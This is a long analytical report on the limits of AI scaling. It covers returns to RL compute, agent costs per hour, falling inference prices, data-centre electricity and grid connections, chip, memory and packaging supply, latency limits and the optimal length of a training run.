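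A chart that xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the company was already using as much compute for RL as for pretraining, as in the third row. Ord estimated in November 2025 that the industry had increased RL compute about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total cost by about a million. In the original post, *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord expected cheap RL scaling to end after one more tenfold increase. The paper, published a month later, allowed for a hundredfold increase.

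### What direct studies of RL training found

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that more inference is often the more efficient choice for tasks a model can already solve, but doubts the 10,000-fold figure. The figure rests on slopes that Ord read from a few points, and outsiders don't know the details of the training. OpenAI also had little reason to use RL compute efficiently while it was a small part of the budget. And RL has made some tasks possible that earlier models could not do with any amount of inference, so for those tasks RL compute has no equivalent in inference compute.

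Khatri and colleagues measured returns to RL directly, in experiments that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They fitted the score to an S-shaped curve:

score = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R₀ is the score before RL training, A is the ceiling that the score approaches, C is the RL compute, and M is the compute needed for half the possible gain. B sets how steep the curve is. For ScaleRL, the paper's best method, B was about 2, so going from 10% to 90% of the possible gain took a ninefold increase in compute, from a third of M to three times M. Replacing ScaleRL's way of calculating the updates with an older one lowered B to 1.77, and the same improvement then took a twelvefold increase.

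Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run and closely predicted the results of the second half. They also found that methods differ in their ceilings as well as in how quickly they approach them. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised one method's ceiling from 52% to 61% on unseen problems. Some methods that looked better with little compute fell behind with more.

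These results weaken Ord's case in one way and support it in another. Epoch AI notes that ScaleRL's slope was more than twice that of GRPO, a common RL method. If OpenAI could double its slope in the same way, RL would match inference in Ord's comparison. But the experiments used far less compute than o1 or o3, and their curve flattened much sooner than OpenAI's. For many more tenfold increases in RL compute to keep improving performance, a developer has to keep raising the ceiling. Using a larger model is one way to do this. Khatri and colleagues also trained the larger Llama 4 Scout, which passed the final score of their main 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute that model used.

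More recent work makes it harder to trust forecasts far beyond the data, whether they assume a straight line or a ceiling. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model and found that a straight line and an S-curve fitted the early results almost equally well. They then continued two training runs to nearly twice the compute. The run on maths problems stayed closer to the straight line, while the run on maths and coding problems flattened. Forecasts held up for maths but were less reliable for coding and planning. Meta reports straight-line gains for Muse Spark, but its charts show training in steps, and each step can take more compute as answers get longer.

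The return on RL also depends on the pretraining before it. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained small models on chess games and then used RL to teach them chess puzzles. Each tenfold increase in RL compute added a fixed number of points, which was larger for models pretrained on more games. A one-billion-parameter language model showed the same pattern on maths. For the chess models, the best share of compute for RL rose from about 20% to 28% as total compute increased. Ord's exchange rate may therefore improve as base models do, although the models in this study are tiny by industry standards.

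Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, trained agents to play two video games and found that predictability also depends on how performance is measured. The average game score was hard to predict, but ratings based on which agent did better in the same game rose by about 220 to 240 points per tenfold increase in compute. On the usual rating scale, an agent with ten times the compute would therefore win roughly 80% of comparisons. The forecasts held for up to a hundred times more compute. Even so, Zheng and colleagues doubt that every RL task has a scaling law, because the best model size in one game did not grow steadily with compute.

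Ord's claims that gains from RL require multiplying compute, and that RL can no longer grow at almost no cost, are thus well supported. The specific rate is much less certain. Researchers have checked forecasts for language models only up to about two or three times the compute used for fitting, whereas Ord's conclusion about GPT generations requires extrapolating by a factor of a million.

### What an agent costs per hour of work

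If progress depends on longer reasoning, running costs could rise as fast as abilities. Ord examined this in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), using a METR chart that plots several agents' time horizons against the cost of running them. He divided the cost of a task by the time it takes a skilled person, which gives an hourly rate that can be compared with the roughly $120 an hour that METR's human engineers cost.

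Each agent has a task length at which its hourly rate is lowest, and the rate rises as the agent approaches the longest tasks it can do. The lowest rates ranged from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for o3. GPT-5's rate rose from about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks to $120 on two-hour tasks, and o3's reached $350 on tasks of an hour and a half.

These rates include failed attempts, and an agent fails half the time on tasks at its time horizon. A two-hour attempt by GPT-5 costs $240, the same as the engineer. If users can spot failures at no cost and each retry has the same chance of success, a completed task costs $480 on average.

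Ord found that agents with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly rates, but called the correlation weak at the agents' cheapest points. The chart covers few models, and METR's estimates of some OpenAI prices may be several times too high. Grok 4 is also a counterexample, since its lowest hourly rate matched that of Sonnet 3.5, which is about a year older.

The forum post *Agent economics* argues that falling prices won't solve the problem. It builds on Ord's finding that agents on METR's tasks fail at a roughly constant rate for each minute the task would take a person. At that rate, an agent that completes half of its two-hour tasks would succeed at an eight-hour task once in 16 attempts. Lengthening the task from two hours to eight multiplies an engineer's cost by 4 and the agent's cost per success by 32.

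In this model, an agent whose attempts cost a tenth of the human wage is cheaper than a person on tasks of up to about 6.6 hours. Cutting its price by another factor of ten or doubling its horizon would each raise that limit to 13.3 hours. Price cuts therefore help more than the post suggests, though each further tenfold cut adds only another 6.6 hours. Horizons doubled about every seven months in METR's original data.

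### What a fixed level of performance costs

Ord looks at the best models at a given time, while Epoch AI tracks how the cost of a result changes after a model first achieves it. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. The newer model's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in those eight months, which is equivalent to about fivefold a year.

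This cost falls as smaller models learn to imitate the reasoning of larger ones, developers train models to reason more concisely, and chips and the software that runs the models become more efficient. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the overall cost falls 5- to 10-fold per year. At the 10-fold rate, a task that costs $50,000 when an AI first manages it would cost $500 two years later.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) use a large collection of current and past prices and also find that the price of a given benchmark score has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. But they add that much of the recent progress on advanced benchmarks was possible only with more expensive models.

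Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that prices per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, but by very different amounts across tasks. These figures miss part of the cost of reasoning models, which use so many tokens that they can be expensive even when each token is cheap.

The trend may also exaggerate how much cheaper useful work has become. Small models that imitate larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than elsewhere, and Epoch AI finds them more brittle. Prices can also fall because sellers accept lower profits. *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?* found much smaller price falls among models with open licences than among all models at the same score, and suggests that cheap open models may have forced companies to lower the prices of their own models.

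### How prices can fall while the best results cost more

The two trends are compatible because one is in the price of the newest task agents can do, and the other is in the price of a given task over time. For example, each year's best agent could do a previously impossible task at three times the price of the previous year's new task, and the price of each task could then fall fivefold a year.

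| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | $100 | $20 | $4 |
| Task B | impossible | $300 | $60 |
| Task C | impossible | impossible | $900 |

Each task gets cheaper over time, as Epoch AI and Gundlach and colleagues find, but the newest task costs more each year, as Ord fears. A customer who will pay no more than $100 waits about 8 months for task B after it becomes possible, and about 16 months for task C. What this customer can afford therefore improves at about 60% of the speed of the best results.

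The delay disappears if the new tasks are worth more. If task B would take a person three times as long as task A, then $300 for task B is the same hourly rate as before. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* says that most progress in 2025 was probably of this kind, with agents doing larger jobs at a similar fraction of the human cost. Its charts use invented data, so they illustrate the idea without testing it. Ord's hourly rates already account for the size of the task. They are weak evidence that costs grew faster than task length, since they cover too few models to settle the question.

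Even using an hourly rate means assuming that a task twice as long is worth exactly twice as much. A commenter in *The scaling sequence discussion thread with Toby Ord* finds this implausible, and interprets OpenAI as claiming that the value of better models grows exponentially along with their cost. If so, customers might pay a higher hourly rate for long tasks.

The price of the best models also depends on how much computing capacity is available. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Epoch AI expects that a shortage would raise that price and push everyday users towards smaller models. It thinks these smaller models would soon match today's best, so those users might still see steady improvement.

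## Electricity: how much is needed and how fast it can be supplied

Chips can't run until the building that houses them has power. The world as a whole has plenty of electricity. It generated 32,402 TWh in 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *IEA says solar could beat coal by 2035* (2026). The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that data centres of all kinds used 485 TWh, or about 1.5% of that total.

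The expected growth in data centre demand is also small compared with growth in world demand. The IEA forecasts that world demand will grow 3.6% a year, according to Semafor's *Global electricity demand to surge through 2030, report finds* (2026). One year of that growth is more than 1,100 TWh, about twice what the IEA expects data centres to add in the five years to 2030. Developers struggle instead to get a very large supply at one site by a certain date.

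### From one chip to a whole site

A site must supply more power for each chip than the chip is rated to draw. In Nvidia's 72-chip rack, each Blackwell chip draws up to about 1.2 kilowatts (kW). The full rack draws roughly 120 kW, or 1.67 kW per chip, because it also contains ordinary processors, network switches and power converters. The site needs further power for cooling, the network between racks and losses in its transformers. The table assumes these add 20%.

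| | Power per chip | Power for 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Chip alone | 1.2 kW | 120 MW |
| Chip and its share of the rack | 1.67 kW | 167 MW |
| With cooling and other site needs | 2.0 kW | 200 MW |

A 1 GW site could therefore run about 500,000 of these chips. The largest AI data centre operating in September 2026, by Epoch AI's ranking, was Colossus 2, owned by Elon Musk's xAI, with a capacity of about 946 MW. If it used only these chips, it could run about 470,000.

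Manufacturers are also putting more power into each rack. The IEA reports that the power density of AI servers rose 11-fold between 2020 and 2025, and expects another fourfold rise by 2027. A rack the size of a large refrigerator could then have the same peak demand as 65 households. Denser racks need new kinds of cooling and electrical equipment, whose makers also have to expand, but the higher density doesn't change how much power a given chip needs.

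### Power and energy in training and inference

The largest training runs now draw more than 100 MW, according to Epoch AI. A run that draws 100 MW for 100 days uses 240 gigawatt-hours, which costs about $14 million at $60 per megawatt-hour. Finishing the same run in 50 days would take twice as many chips and a 200 MW power connection, but the energy use and the electricity bill would stay about the same.

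Training also strains a power supply because the chips all calculate at the same time and then pause to exchange results, so their demand rises and falls together. The IEA reports repeated swings of more than half a site's rated server load within a second.

Inference consists of many separate requests, so a company can run it at smaller sites and send each request to whichever one has power. But demand rises and falls with users' activity, and users won't wait until the middle of the night for an answer.

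It is very hard to forecast how much energy inference will need. The IEA estimates that the energy used per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, and that replacing every conventional internet search with a simple AI text query would take less than 4 TWh a year. But reasoning, video and agent tasks can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy than simple text queries. If each query used 250 times as much energy, the same number of queries could use up to 1,000 TWh a year, about as much as the IEA expects all data centres to use in 2030. Electricity demand could therefore rise, stay flat or fall as efficiency improves, depending on what people ask models to do.

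### The projection of 4 to 16 GW

For training, there is a more definite forecast. Epoch AI and EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, project that the largest training runs in 2030 will draw 4 to 16 GW. They start from growth in training compute of four- to fivefold a year and divide it by two trends that reduce the power needed:

- The energy efficiency of AI chips improves by 26% to 40% a year, so each unit of power does more computing.
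- Training runs get longer, by an expected 10% to 20% a year, which spreads the work over more days.

With values near the middle of these ranges, power grows by 4.5 ÷ (1.33 × 1.15), or about 2.9-fold a year. Published growth rates range from the historical 2.2-fold a year up to this figure. In a little under five years, the power needed for a run would grow from 100 MW to 4 GW at the lower rate, or to 16 GW at the higher one.

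The higher rate assumes that training runs will stop getting much longer. Their length used to grow by 26% to 50% a year, but many now exceed 100 days, and developers don't want to spend much longer on a method that may soon be out of date. If they don't lengthen runs, they need more power to keep compute growing at the same rate. Epoch AI also raises the possibility that they could accept slower growth in compute instead.

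The range describes how much power developers would need if the trends continued. The projection doesn't model in detail whether power companies could supply it, and Epoch AI is especially unsure about the upper end. Its earlier study of bottlenecks found that fourfold yearly growth in compute was possible through 2030 and would require more than 5 GW, which is close to the lower end of the range.

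### What the electricity costs

A 1 GW site running at full power uses 8.76 TWh a year, which would cost about $530 million at $60 per MWh. The price may well be higher, since IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate as power systems adjust* (2026) reports that war in the Middle East has disrupted gas markets and made generation more expensive in many regions.

The equipment costs far more than the electricity. *World Energy Outlook 2026*, the IEA's main annual report, published on 19 November 2026, projects a further $4 trillion of data-centre-related investment by 2030. This covers buildings, chips, grids, batteries and gas turbines, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). The outlook projects 120 GW of new capacity over the same period, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double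 by 2030*, so the investment works out to about $33 billion per GW.

This is a rough average. Some of the money may pay for replacing equipment at existing sites, which would make the figure too high for a new site. But about a quarter of the new capacity is for ordinary computing, which uses cheaper chips, so an AI site probably costs more than the average.

Spread over five years, the $33 billion of equipment would cost $6.7 billion a year, nearly 13 times the electricity bill. Even over ten years, it would cost six times as much as the electricity. Doubling the price of electricity would raise the combined yearly cost by 7% in the five-year case and 14% in the ten-year case. A company that expects rapid growth would probably accept either increase.

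A late connection does much more damage than a high electricity price. Assuming the equipment lasts five years, a finished 1 GW site that waits a month for power loses about $560 million of the equipment's value, slightly more than a year's electricity would cost. Developers can avoid part of this loss by taking delivery of the chips later, but they still lose a month of revenue and research, so it makes sense to pay well above the market price for power that arrives sooner. Developers who can afford to build the site are limited more by when they can get power than by its price.

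### How a site gets a grid connection

A large data centre typically has to go through these steps, which can overlap:

1. The developer applies to the local utility and states where the site will be, how much power it will draw at its peak and when it wants to start.
2. The utility and the grid operator study whether the power plants, lines and substations could serve the site at the busiest hours, including when a major line or plant fails.
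3. The developer and the utility agree who will pay for any upgrades.
4. The utility orders transformers, builds a substation and, if necessary, strengthens the lines. Someone may also have to build a new power plant.
5. The utility switches on the supply, often in stages.

Rob Gramlich, president of the consulting firm Grid Strategies, gives two reasons for the grid's slow expansion in *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Thousands of connected parts have to work together, so each large change needs careful study. American electricity demand had also barely grown for about 25 years, and utilities lost practice at building. Utilities generally don't connect customers they can't serve reliably, so Gramlich expects long waits for full service more than widespread blackouts.

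Companies typically ask for a gigawatt within two years. American power plants that began operating in 2025 had requested a grid connection a median of five years earlier. That wait applies to plants, and a data centre can connect sooner where the grid has spare capacity. But a data centre that depends on a new plant may have to wait for that plant too, so a site finished in two years could stand idle for three more.

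New transmission lines can take even longer. Tom's Hardware, citing the IEA's outlook, reports that a renewable power plant takes one to five years to complete and that transmission work can take three to five times as long. A plant built in one year might therefore wait another two to four years for its line.

Utilities also need equipment that is in short supply. Gas turbine orders rose 70% in 2025, according to the IEA, and some transformers and power electronics depend on inputs from a few producers, notably in China. In its November outlook, the agency expects shortages of power equipment to last for several years. More spending can lead manufacturers to expand, but until they do, it mostly determines which customers get equipment first.

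Utilities also face the risk that a developer will ask for a gigawatt and then use only part of it, or cancel. They have begun to ask developers for more money in advance so that other customers don't have to pay for unused equipment. Demand forecasts also keep changing. In 2025 NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, projected that summer peak demand would rise by more than 224 GW in ten years, 69% more than the rise it had projected a year earlier.

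Some of this demand will never appear. Data centres fill up with servers gradually, and the IEA notes that they often start with a larger connection than they need. By its figures, the world's data centres have a capacity of 120 GW and would use 1,050 TWh a year at full power, but they used 485 TWh in 2025. Even allowing for the capacity added since then, they seem to draw only about half of what they could.

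### Ways around the wait

Many American developers plan to generate their own power, mostly from natural gas. *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı*, from the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber, reports that by August 2026 the IEA had counted plans for about 180 GW of new gas plants linked to American data centres, nearly as much gas capacity as the European Union has. Some sites, including Colossus 2, already use their own power.

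A data centre that relies on its own power plant must build more capacity than it uses, because generators need maintenance and sometimes fail, and the site's demand swings quickly. A grid can draw on hundreds of other plants when this happens. The IEA calculates that on-site gas plants must be 30% to 70% larger than the demand they serve, so a 1 GW data centre needs 1.3 to 1.7 GW of generators. These come from the same manufacturers that supply utilities. Some companies have turned to jet engines instead, but turbine blades for those are scarce too.

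In its April 2026 report, the IEA found from satellite images that only about a fifth of American on-site gas projects had begun clearing land or building. It expected 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas to power data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. That is 8% to 15% of the 180 GW planned, although some of the planned plants may also feed the grid. On-site gas can help individual companies significantly, but it can't replace the grid for the whole industry within a few years.

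Batteries can absorb the rapid swings in a training run's power demand and carry a site through a brief shortage. The IEA thinks data centres could install 20 to 25 GW of them by 2030. But batteries need another source of power to charge them. A battery that holds four hours of energy can get a site through an evening peak, but a day-long interruption would leave the site without power for the remaining 20 hours.

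A developer can also accept a connection that the utility may interrupt when the grid is under strain, so that the utility doesn't have to build for the few hours a year when demand peaks. By the earlier estimate for a 1 GW site, 88 hours of interruptions a year, or 1% of the time, would waste about $67 million of equipment time, which is a hundredth of what connecting a year earlier would save.

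This arrangement suits training better than inference, because a developer can save a half-trained model and resume later, though a company can redirect inference requests to another region if it has spare chips there. It is much less attractive if interruptions are frequent or unpredictable, and it helps only where the grid has enough capacity for most of the year.

Splitting a training run across several sites avoids the need for one enormous power connection. Google DeepMind has already trained models across more than one data centre campus, and Epoch AI sees growing evidence that this is technically feasible. The sites need high-capacity links to exchange updates to the model, and chips sit idle if they have to wait for data from far away. A developer who splits a 4 GW run equally across four sites also still needs a 1 GW connection at each.

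Restarting a closed nuclear reactor can restore a large, steady supply of electricity that already has a grid connection. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy the output of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania once its owner had restarted it. The reactor's capacity is about 835 MW, less than Colossus 2 needs. Only a few closed American reactors are intact enough to restart.

Contracts for renewable power mostly determine who pays for energy over a year, so they do less to relieve the shortage than it often appears. A solar farm can generate as much electricity in a year as a data centre uses, but it can't supply the data centre at night. According to Tom's Hardware, renewables make up nearly half of the power that data centres contract to buy, while coal and gas plants generate closer to 60% of the power data centres use.

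### Evidence of growth and of delay

Despite these obstacles, construction has been very fast. For its 2026 outlook, the IEA used satellite images to track 93 data centres designed for AI. Their estimated capacity rose from under 2 GW to 17 GW in the two years to September 2026. Asianet Newsable describes this as a tenfold increase, which amounts to a doubling about every seven months. The sites should reach about 50 GW when complete.

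These figures probably overstate the growth of overall AI capacity. The IEA chose large sites that companies are building or expanding, so the sample leaves out older data centres that have stopped growing. It also inferred capacity from what had been built, and a finished building may still lack chips or a full power supply. Electricity use grew much more slowly, by 17% in 2025 for all data centres and by 50% for those focused on AI.

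The outlook projects that data centres will use 1,000 TWh in 2030, roughly twice as much as in 2025 and slightly more than the 950 TWh in the April report. The largest technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, and in April the IEA expected that spending to rise by 75% in 2026. Yet in a June presentation, *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026), the IEA kept its central forecast close to its 2025 forecast because of bottlenecks in energy and technology supply chains.

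Expected electricity use has not risen in proportion to spending. Limited power supply is only part of the explanation, since the IEA also points to shortages of memory and advanced chip packaging. The agency thinks investment in removing these bottlenecks could speed up growth after 2030.

Planned capacity in Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland far exceeds the peak demand that local grids can support. The IEA doesn't expect companies to build all of it. Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh expects 50% to 60% of data centre projects to miss the one- to two-year schedules that developers hope for. This is one specialist's forecast, and a project that misses such an optimistic schedule may be only a few months late. The forecast is little help in estimating how many projects will never open.

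Local opposition may be harder to overcome than slow equipment deliveries. *A 'mismatch in timing'* (Arshad, 2026) reports that American voters rejected data centre development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on 3 November 2026. In a survey that summer, 61% of adults opposed new data centres in their area. Developers can move to places that welcome them, but they have fewer choices if they also need spare grid capacity.

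Much of the opposition to data centres is about electricity bills, and the evidence on whether they raise bills is mixed. A Cornell University study estimated that data centres raised wholesale prices in 2025 by nearly 20% in the southern San Francisco Bay Area and by almost 17% around Dallas and Fort Worth. Wholesale prices make up 30% to 50% of a household bill, so a 20% rise would add 6% to 10% to the bill if suppliers passed it on in full. The IEA has not found a clear relationship between growth in data centre capacity and electricity prices. Both findings could be right, because prices can rise where the grid is crowded and fall where a new customer helps pay for idle equipment.

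The Cornell researchers also found that data centres paid only 38% of the $8.25 billion in infrastructure costs linked to their growth on four grids in 2025. The remaining $5.1 billion is little more than 1% of what the largest technology companies invested that year, so they could easily have paid it. Doing so might have reduced the opposition, but it would not have produced transformers or power lines any sooner.

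### Testing the comparison of 19% with 2%

The insurance broker Howden calculates that power to American data centres has grown by an average of 19% a year since 2000, while grid capacity has grown by 2%. Howden sells insurance against the risks of data centre projects, so it has a commercial interest in drawing attention to those risks. The comparison is also misleading on its own because the two percentages apply to very different amounts.

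According to Howden, data centres took about 5% of American grid capacity in 2025. If their demand grows by 19% a year, they need an extra 0.95% of the grid's capacity each year, while the grid adds 2%. Data centres therefore need about half of the new capacity, even though their demand grows about ten times as fast as the grid.

But other customers need the rest of the new capacity. Osmonbekov quotes Gramlich's estimate that data centres account for about half of the growth in American demand, with electric vehicles, heating and factories among the other causes. On these numbers the grid is growing just fast enough to meet demand, with no spare capacity for delays or for places where demand is concentrated. If both of Howden's growth rates continued, data centres alone would need all the new capacity once their share passed 10.5%, around 2030.

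National totals also suggest that supply can keep up with demand, but with little to spare. IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth* forecasts that American electricity consumption will grow by close to 2% a year to 2030, more than twice the rate of the past decade. Grid capacity has historically grown at about the forecast rate. But a grid that meets yearly consumption can still fall short on a hot evening, particularly if many of the new plants are solar.

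Howden's forecast for 2030 is less plausible. Howden estimates that data centres might have to get 58% of their power, or about 110 GW, from outside the grid to keep to 5% of grid capacity. That implies a total of about 190 GW for American data centres, while the IEA expects 240 GW for the whole world. The 110 GW is at least four times the IEA's estimate for on-site gas. Howden itself considers this outcome unlikely, so its calculation is better evidence that demand can't keep growing at 19% under the 5% limit than that companies will build 110 GW of off-grid plants.

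### Whether the largest runs can get 4 to 16 GW

The IEA's forecasts provide a check on the projection by Epoch AI and EPRI. In its November outlook, the IEA forecast that AI data centres would use about 350 TWh more a year by 2030, and in April it expected their consumption to triple from 2025. Together these imply an increase from about 175 TWh in 2025 to 525 TWh in 2030, or an average draw of 60 GW in 2030. If training still uses about a third of AI power then, as Epoch AI estimates it does now, training worldwide would draw about 20 GW.

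A 4 GW run would take a fifth of this, which seems possible for one of the leading developers. A 16 GW run would take four fifths, leaving very little for its competitors. A developer could free up some power for a few months by postponing experiments, but the upper end of the range would probably require much faster growth in supply than the IEA expects, or far fewer developers.

The 93 sites will average about half a gigawatt each when complete, so a 4 GW run would need the capacity of about eight average sites, or of a few of the multi-gigawatt sites that companies have planned. A 16 GW run would need almost a third of the capacity of all 93.

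A shortage of power would slow the growth of training compute without stopping it, because chips would still become more efficient and runs could still get somewhat longer. If the power available to the largest run grew by 50% a year, as AI data centres' electricity use did in 2025, the middle values for efficiency and duration imply that training compute would grow about 2.3-fold a year (1.5 × 1.33 × 1.15). If power grew by only 25% a year, enough to triple it in about five years, compute would grow about 1.9-fold a year. Both rates are well below the recent four- to fivefold annual growth.

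## Chips, memory and money

A developer that can't get power from the grid can sometimes generate its own. It has no such fallback for chips, because one Taiwanese company makes nearly all the advanced ones.

### How an AI chip is made

IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*, a guide from a think tank on AI policy, divides the work into design, fabrication and packaging. Separate manufacturers supply the memory, so in practice there are four jobs:

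1. Nvidia, Google, Amazon or another company designs the chip.
2. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the processor. Its machines etch many copies of the circuit into a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, which TSMC cuts into pieces called logic dies. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, builds the machines that etch the finest patterns.
3. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM). As SemiAnalysis' *AI Capacity Constraints* explains, they stack eight or more thin memory dies on top of a control die and connect them with vertical wires through the silicon.
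4. TSMC mounts the logic dies and the memory stacks close together in one package. This is advanced packaging, and TSMC's main process for it is CoWoS ("chip on wafer on substrate").

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the most expensive component of an AI chip, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). It is worth the price because processors often have to wait for data. For example, Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, takes up about 500 gigabytes. By Epoch AI's figures, a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips can read 576 terabytes a second from its memory, so reading the whole model once takes about 0.87 milliseconds. The rack has to do this for every new token, however fast its processors are. Providers process many requests together because one reading can produce a token for each of hundreds of users.

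### Which part is scarce

Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM in 2025, measured by value, according to Epoch AI. They used only about 11% of the most advanced logic wafers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer* concludes that logic was less of a constraint, since AI companies could get more of it by outbidding phone and PC makers. Packaging and HBM had hardly any other buyers to outbid, so more supply had to come from new production lines.

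Memory makers converted some production lines from ordinary memory to HBM. This helped raise memory prices for phones, cars and games consoles, but supply still fell short of demand. In December 2025, a Micron executive called the shortage "the most significant disconnect between demand and supply" in 25 years in the industry.

HBM is probably still the scarcest part in late 2026, though the evidence is indirect. Epoch AI updated its overview in November 2026 and still describes demand as ahead of supply, but its judgement that HBM was perhaps the tightest constraint is from late 2025. In June 2026, the IEA also blamed memory and packaging for holding back data centres.

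Logic wafers may not stay easy to get. If AI companies need 60% more of them each year while total output grows by 12% a year, AI's share would rise from 11% in 2025 to about 45% in 2029. AI companies would then have far fewer phone makers left to outbid for wafers.

### How fast the supply is growing

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. In 2023, when Nvidia's H100 chip went into mass use, it grew about sixfold. Epoch AI's earlier estimate that total capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022 includes that surge.

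Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant. The apparent slowdown may also reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, which did not yet appear in the company's sales for the quarter to July 2026. By contrast, the computing power of the Google chips that Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of its recent publications.

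*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) breaks down similar growth in the leading AI supercomputers. The number of chips and the performance of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year, so total performance grew about 2.5-fold a year. Hardware costs grew 1.9-fold a year, so each dollar bought roughly 30% more computing every year.

These figures contradict Dettmers's claim that GPU performance per dollar peaked around 2018. Later chips continued the trend. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* reports that Nvidia's B100, which came a year and a half after the H100, has about 1.7 times the performance at a fairly similar price. The B200 does about three times as much computing per watt as the A100 from 2020. But Dettmers is right that gains have come from using fewer bits for each number. Halving the bits roughly doubles a chip's speed, and AI developers have gone from 32 bits to 8 or even 4. There is little room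 to go lower, so future chips will have to improve in other ways.

Training compute has grown much faster than chip supply. Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a range of four to six. Both trends can continue only while the largest runs use a growing share of the world's chips. When *AI in 2030* appeared in 2025, a leading run used about 2.5% of installed capacity. If training compute grows fivefold a year and capacity grows 2.5-fold, that share doubles every year. Epoch AI has estimated that one developer could devote at most 26% to a run, and the share would pass that limit around the start of 2029. After that, training compute could grow only as fast as the supply of chips, unless runs became longer.

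The same limit applies to companies as a whole. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to increase their compute faster than the world total because much of the world's AI compute belongs to others. Within a few years, they may use so much of the world's AI compute that they can't keep growing faster than the total.

### The time it takes chips to exchange data

Adding chips to a training run helps less once the chips have to wait for each other. A model processes text in layers, and each layer needs the results of the previous one. When several chips share a layer, they must exchange results before any can continue. Each exchange takes a few millionths of a second, and adding chips doesn't shorten it.

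Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* calculates where this becomes a limit. On chips within one server, a calculation and the data exchange that follows take at least 13.7 microseconds. Each layer needs eight of these steps for every batch of text, four on the way forward and four on the way back, which adds up to about 110 microseconds.

Larger batches reduce the number of times the model has to do this. But beyond a certain size, called the critical batch size, adding text to a batch improves the model very little. The study starts from batches of 60 million tokens, the size people have speculated OpenAI used for GPT-4.

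At that batch size, a model with 700 trillion parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, would need about 230 million batches. For training to finish in nine months, each batch could take only a tenth of a second. That is enough for about 850 layers at 120 microseconds each, roughly the number such a model might have. The run would use 6 × 10³¹ FLOP, and a larger run would not finish in nine months.

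In practice, such a run would have to spread each layer over many servers, which raises the delay to about 400 microseconds and lowers the limit to 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP. The limit rises if larger models can use larger batches. Epoch AI's final range for the limit is 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP. The largest known run, for Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If training compute grew fivefold a year, it would reach the bottom of that range at the end of 2030.

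Engineers can also raise the limit with larger servers, more direct connections between them or models with fewer layers. Under the study's assumptions, halving the delay would allow a run almost three times as large.

Data centres can be far apart and still train a very large model together. Signals would take about 110 milliseconds to synchronise one update over an 11,000-kilometre loop of fibre across the United States. At that rate, a 300-day run could make 240 million updates, enough for about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. The amount of data sent between sites is a tighter limit. With a single network switch at each site, an update for a model of 16 trillion parameters would take about five seconds, and the largest possible run would be 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Developers can raise this limit by installing more switches and fibre, which would cost little compared with the chips.

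### When a longer run is not worth the wait

A longer run gets more computing out of the same chips, but it has to start earlier, with older methods and hardware.

Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result threefold a year and that hardware performance per dollar improves 1.35-fold a year. Starting a year later therefore makes each day of training about four times as productive (3 × 1.35 = 4.05). If a model has to be ready on a fixed date, the value of a training run of L years is proportional to L × 4.05^(−L). The value is highest when L is 1/ln(4.05), or 0.71 years, which gives the published estimate of 8.6 months.

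| Length of run | Effective training, compared with the best length |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 67% |
| 6 months | 94% |
| 8.6 months | 100% |
| 12 months | 94% |
| 18 months | 70% |

A developer that stops at six months, short of the nine-month limit, loses only 6% and gets a model to test and sell sooner. Epoch AI's range for the best length is 6.1 to 14.2 months, because the best length would be shorter if algorithms improved faster.

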